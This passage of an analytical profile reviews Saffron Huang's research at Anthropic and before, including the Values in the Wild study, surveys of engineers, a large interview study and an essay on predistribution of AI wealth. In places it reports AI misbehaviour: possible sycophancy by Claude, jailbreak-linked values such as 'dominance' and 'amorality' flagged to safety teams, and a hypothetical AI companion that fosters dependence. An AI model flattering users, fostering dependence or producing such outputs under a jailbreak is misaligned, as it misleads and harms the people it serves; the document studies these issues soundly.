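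That is one principle out of 75, but it filled a gap, because Anthropic's constitution had opposed discrimination in general without mentioning accessibility. In a policy memo, Anthropic argued that public input can reveal blind spots like this. OpenAI had promised only to consider and respond to the findings of CIP's earlier assembly, so a change to a commercial model was a step forward, though Anthropic still decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

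In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document explaining how it wants Claude to behave and why. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and would probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. The announcement describes no public input process and doesn't mention the disability principle. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. These sources don't establish whether the 2023 experiment influenced the new text.

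### Joining Anthropic

The experiment featured prominently in TIME's joint entry for Huang and Siddarth on its 2024 list of influential people in AI. TIME disclosed that its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic. That September, Huang joined the Anthropic team she had worked with.

She had been choosing between Anthropic and graduate school at MIT. Ganguli had made a similar move himself. He was the founding research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI before he started the societal impacts team. He told Field that he asked Huang and another recruit, Kunal Handa, what they wanted to accomplish in a PhD, and they described work his team was already doing. He argued that at Anthropic they could do that work with engineers, designers and product managers, while in academia they would be "lone wolf-ing it". He also valued the company's data on how people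 use Claude, which he couldn't have studied from outside.

They worried mainly that a university might give them more freedom to publish findings that made AI companies look bad. Ganguli told them that, in his experience so far, the team could publish such findings, even when they revealed problems Anthropic needed to fix. He later told Field that the team had always had "full buy-in from leadership".

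Field's December 2025 article gives some reasons for caution. The team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000, and its work was subject to Anthropic's approval. Public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit and refused to show Field the team's desks or a photograph of them. Anthropic was also under political pressure from the Trump administration, which could make an unwelcome report riskier.

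Some evidence supports Ganguli's assurance, since the team had published research on misuse that Anthropic's own safety systems had missed. But Anthropic could fix that problem and take credit for doing so. A finding that threatened its sales or its relations with the government would be a harder test, and if the company blocked such a study, outsiders might never hear of it. The team members Field interviewed said they had seen no tangible reason to worry, though most wanted Anthropic to use their research more in Claude itself.

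## Research on Anthropic's societal impacts team

At Anthropic, Huang moved from studying what goes into a model, as in the constitution experiment, to studying what happens once people use it. She has led three large studies there, covering the values Claude shows in conversation, how it changes the work of Anthropic's engineers, and what its users want from AI and fear about it.

### Claude's values in conversation

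*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines the values a model expresses in real conversations. Researchers often test a model's values with questionnaires designed for people, such as personality tests, but the answers may be a poor guide to how the model behaves when a student asks it for career advice. Huang and her colleagues counted as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to influence an answer, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy". This definition covers the model's visible behaviour and makes no claim about what goes on inside it.

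To protect users' privacy, the team used Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across many conversations. Huang also co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced it. A language model reads each conversation and writes short labels for it, leaving out private details. The system then discards any label that applies to only one or a few conversations and checks the rest again for private information. Researchers work with the labels and totals and don't read the conversations.

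The team began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A model filtered out those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that Claude and the user expressed in each conversation. Claude's values could be implied. If someone complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, that counts as Claude valuing "personal agency", even if the phrase never comes up. To protect privacy, the team counted only the values that users stated outright.

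The extraction produced 3,307 distinct values for Claude and 2,483 for users. Human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time. Clustering software sorted Claude's values into 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions. The most common individual values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%.

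Those two are no surprise in an assistant that Anthropic trained to be helpful. The rarer values vary more with the task. To find which ones went with which tasks, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together (O) with how often they would if the two were unrelated (E):

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − value's share of the total) × (1 − task's share of the total)).

The team counted a score above 4.33 as significant, a strict threshold because they made many comparisons. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.55 in discussions of controversial historical events, and "healthy boundaries" stood out in relationship advice. The paper treats a higher score as a stronger association. But the score also rises with the amount of data, so a common task can outscore a rare one even if the association is no stronger.

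Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of the conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. The remaining third or so contained no user values to respond to. Excluding those, Claude supported users about two-thirds of the time and resisted about one time in twelve. Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Claude mostly showed strong resistance when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism".

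In about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear. Labeling the values can't settle the question, because someone who values efficiency probably wants an efficient answer, while someone who values toughness in a dispute with their partner may need to hear something else.

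In a few of the study's conversations, the researchers found values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic had not intended. These were possible signs of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the researchers passed them to the company's safety teams.

A Claude model did the labelling, and because it was trained to be helpful, it may too readily label answers as helpful. The team says Claude may also be better at recognising the principles behind its own answers, which is possible but hard to check using only Claude. The labels also don't measure quality, since an answer can display "thoroughness" and still be wrong. The study is therefore good evidence of how Claude presented itself in one week of 2025, but weaker evidence of how well its training worked. According to the paper's contribution statement, Huang led the project, developed its core ideas,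 ran the experiments, built the hierarchy of values and wrote the paper.

### Anthropic's own engineers

In August 2025 Huang's team surveyed 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, dating from February and August. Anthropic (2025) published the results in December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Huang led the project, designed and carried out the surveys, interviews and data analysis, and wrote the article. Bryan Seethor co-designed the surveys and interviews.

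Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They put their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20%. About 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building dashboards or fixing small annoyances. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They tended to delegate tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and keep design decisions for themselves.

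Claude also worked more independently in the August transcripts. Its longest run without human input averaged 21.2 actions per transcript, up from 9.8 in February, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Work on new features grew from 14% to 37% of Claude Code use in the sample, but these shares don't measure how much more work the engineers did in total.

In interviews, engineers described what the study calls the "paradox of supervision". They need coding skills to check Claude's work, but they may lose those skills by letting Claude write the code. One security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to see the problem. A senior engineer had learned to judge code by writing it "the hard way" and thought someone newer would have to make a deliberate effort to do the same. Some engineers now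 occasionally practise without AI, while others don't expect to need the old skills again.

A later study by Anthropic's economists, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), partly supports this worry. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and found that people with more expertise in the subject of the task succeeded more often. But on coding tasks, people in every major occupation did nearly as well as software engineers, so knowing the subject may now matter more than knowing how to program. The study counted a session as successful if there was evidence such as code passing its tests, but code that is smart in a dangerous way might pass them too.

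The survey's productivity figures are much less reliable than its account of how people work. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, starts by asking for the respondent's name, so employees were not anonymous when they told their employer how well its main product worked. About half had answered an open invitation on Slack, which probably attracted people with strong views about Claude. The question about the previous year offered five bands, each twenty percentage points wide, and asked about "Claude/other AI tools", so the 28% is an average of rough guesses from memory and isn't only about Claude.

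People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI, found that experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated the benefit. Anthropic replies that its engineers avoid giving Claude the kinds of tasks that caused trouble in that study. Even if they do, choosing tasks well doesn't make someone good at estimating the time saved.

The best support for a large gain is that engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after the company adopted Claude Code. However, this measure counts small changes the same as large ones, and Claude makes small fixes much easier. The rise in use is credible, but the 50% gain could be much too high or too low.

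### 80,508 interviews

Clio shows what people do in a chat, but it can't show how they feel about it or what they do afterwards. To ask people about this, the team used Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude prompted to hold interviews. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three stages. First, Claude drafts a plan from the research goals, and human researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, choosing follow-up questions based on their answers. Finally, the researchers analyse the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool counts how often each theme comes up.

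Kunal Handa led the development of the tool and its first test, on 1,250 professionals. The results are a reason for caution about relying on what people say about their AI use. In the interviews, 65% described AI mainly as a collaborator and 35% as something that did tasks for them. In Anthropic's data on actual Claude use, 47% was collaboration and 49% was Claude doing tasks for people. The two groups were different people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their habits, but many interviewees also mentioned a stigma about using AI at work, which would be a natural reason to do so.

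Huang led the tool's public pilot. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to be interviewed, and 80,508 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which the company believes is the largest qualitative study ever. Huang also led this project, designed and ran the analysis, and wrote the article.

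The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude then sorted the answers, assigning each person one main hope but every concern they had raised, so the percentages for concerns add up to more than 100.

The most common hope, at 18.8%, was to do better work by leaving routine tasks to AI. The next most common were personal transformation (13.7%), which included help with mental health, and help with managing daily life (13.5%). Some people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude followed up by asking why they wanted it, they said they wanted more time with their families. A tick-box survey would probably have recorded only their interest in productivity. Overall, 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they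 hoped for.

Unreliability was the most common concern (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Fewer people complained that AI was too restricted (11.7%) or raised existential risk (6.7%). Concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall.

The same people often had both hopes and fears about AI. Those who valued its emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. People were usually more likely to have experienced the benefits they mentioned than the harms they feared. Of those who mentioned learning with AI, 91% had experienced it, while 46% of those worried about losing the ability to think for themselves had seen that happen. Teachers were among the most likely to have seen it, presumably in their students.

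The interview may have encouraged these pairings, since it asked people for a hope and then for what might go against it. Anthropic argues that question order would have affected every topic about equally, whereas some pairings were much stronger than others. This defence is reasonable, but talkative people may also have mentioned more of everything, good and bad.

Sixty-seven percent of participants felt positive about AI on balance, as did at least 60% in every country. People in South America, Africa and much of Asia were more positive than those in Europe or the United States, and more interested in using AI to start a business without much money. North Americans worried more than average about governance, and Western Europeans about surveillance. People in East Asia worried least about these issues and more about declining thinking skills and loss of meaning. Anthropic suggests that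 people in poorer countries may be more optimistic partly because AI hasn't yet reached their workplaces.

These percentages describe people who had a Claude account, found AI useful enough to keep using it and agreed to talk about it, so they don't represent the public of any country. The study mostly missed people who had tried AI and given up, refused to use it or couldn't get it. Nearly half the participants lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. A larger sample doesn't correct these imbalances. The Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans, matched to the census, is a better guide to what Americans in general thought.

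The study is much better evidence of why people use AI and how it can go wrong for them than of how common each use is. The 6% figure for emotional support may not hold for other groups, but the accounts behind it show how someone comes to rely on a chatbot during a war or after a death. Being interviewed by Claude doesn't seem to have stopped people from criticising it. One South Korean user, who had turned to Claude during a quarrel and lost a friend, told it, "I should have talked with that friend, not you". Others may have been more polite, but there is no way to tell how many unless human interviewers conduct some of the same interviews.

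### Harms that build up over time

Huang had been writing about harms like the lost friendship since before she joined Anthropic. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) first posted *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* while Huang was at CIP. The lead author, Lujain Ibrahim, was a doctoral student at Oxford. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a revised version of the paper in June 2025.

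Most safety tests judge a model's answer to a single prompt. The essay describes a hypothetical student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes the usual tests, yet the student gradually comes to depend on the companion and lets it shape their decisions. The authors find three faults in existing tests: they cover only single exchanges, treat all users as alike, and measure what the model writes instead of its effect on the user, where the harm lies. A test can detect manipulative language, for example, without showing that the language changed anyone's mind.

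They recommend building tests around what users are trying to do, and measuring changes in people's beliefs, feelings and behaviour. Records of real chats are realistic but rarely show what caused what. Controlled experiments can show causes but are expensive and artificial. Simulated users are cheap and expose no one to harm, though they may portray some groups badly. To save money, they also suggest that once an experiment has shown that a certain pattern in a model's replies harms people, developers can look for that pattern with an ordinary automated test.

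The third fault is the most serious because longer conversations and more varied users wouldn't fix it. It also applies to Huang's own later work. *Values in the Wild* measures what Claude writes, not how it affects the reader, and the interviews ask people about effects they may not have noticed. Anthropic has said its next Interviewer study will track how Claude affects the wellbeing of a small group of users over time, which is closer to what the essay recommends. Without a comparison group, though, it would still be hard to tell Claude's effects from those of everything else in users' lives.

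The essay also recommends that AI companies find safe ways to share their usage data, since they hold the most complete records. The team has since run a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregate data on Claude use, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. Aggregate data protects users, but outside researchers can't use it to follow one person's conversations over months.

### Sharing AI's wealth

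Huang's other main essay from 2025, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, returns to the question of who should profit from AI, which also came up in her work on the digital commons. She wrote the essay, published in Noema, with Sam Manning, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue against waiting until AI has made a few people extremely rich and then taxing them.

Huang and Manning criticize universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, and the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would pledge part of their profits if those profits became enormous. An earlier post, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, objected that the Windfall Clause takes effect only after wealth is very concentrated. Huang and Manning add that by then the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid being taxed. They also argue that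 if the economy no longer needs most people's work, and the government no longer needs their taxes, most people will have little leverage to demand a share.

Huang and Manning prefer "predistribution", which means spreading skills and income-producing property widely before inequality appears. The political scientist Jacob Hacker coined the term, according to On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?* Its philosophical basis comes from John Rawls, whose veil of ignorance Huang had helped test at DeepMind. Rawls thought welfare payments could leave wealth and political influence with the same few people, and favoured a "property-owning democracy" in which most citizens have some capital. Their main historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans.

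They argue that AI makes this urgent because it could create enough wealth to narrow existing gaps, could disrupt nearly every industry at once, and is moving fast. They propose that governments and companies invest in people's skills, in infrastructure such as electricity and computing power for poorer regions, and in shared ownership. For example, a national fund could hold stakes in AI companies, and truck drivers could receive shares in the firms that replace them.

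The case for ownership is stronger than the case for training. If AI ends up doing nearly all work, skills will earn people little, while a share in the companies will still pay. But some ownership proposals depend on taxing AI profits or getting companies to hand over equity, which their owners would resist much as they would resist paying for UBI. The main advantage of predistribution is timing, because those owners are less powerful now than they may be later, though voters also have less reason to act before the damage is visible.

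Huang defended the idea in October 2025 on a panel with the journalist Kelsey Piper and two leaders of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. In the transcript, *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, she says she is taking the "anti-cash stance" partly to make the discussion interesting. GiveDirectly's chief executive, Nick Allardice, partly supported her. In the charity's trial in Kenya, people who received a lump sum did better on almost every measure than those who received the same amount monthly over three years, because they invested it. But he was sceptical of training programmes, and thought 800 million people in extreme poverty were a more pressing concern than the future of office workers.

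Piper pointed out that people might sell a share in AI's future profits for five dollars because they didn't understand what it was worth. Huang agreed that "the devil is in the details" and that no good system exists for giving a share to everyone on Earth. She liked the American plan to put $1,000 in an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The account would grow with AI companies if they came to dominate the stock market, although $1,000 is a very small stake.

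Some industry leaders have since taken up the problem, with more emphasis on taxes. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth, warning that they would otherwise get a worse version "designed by a mob". Huang and Manning worry that by the time such a tax is needed, nobody will be able to impose it.

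### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, a research arm under its co-founder Jack Clark, as eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* reported. It brings together the societal impacts team, the economists and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of the models' capabilities. Anthropic says the institute will report "candidly" on what the company learns and will listen to workers at risk of losing their jobs. In its research agenda, the institute also promises more detailed and more frequent data on how AI is affecting work. Because the institute is still part of Anthropic, the earlier questions about the team's independence also apply to it.

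The study of 80,508 interviews came out a week after the launch and appears to be the latest Huang has led. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists her current title as research scientist.
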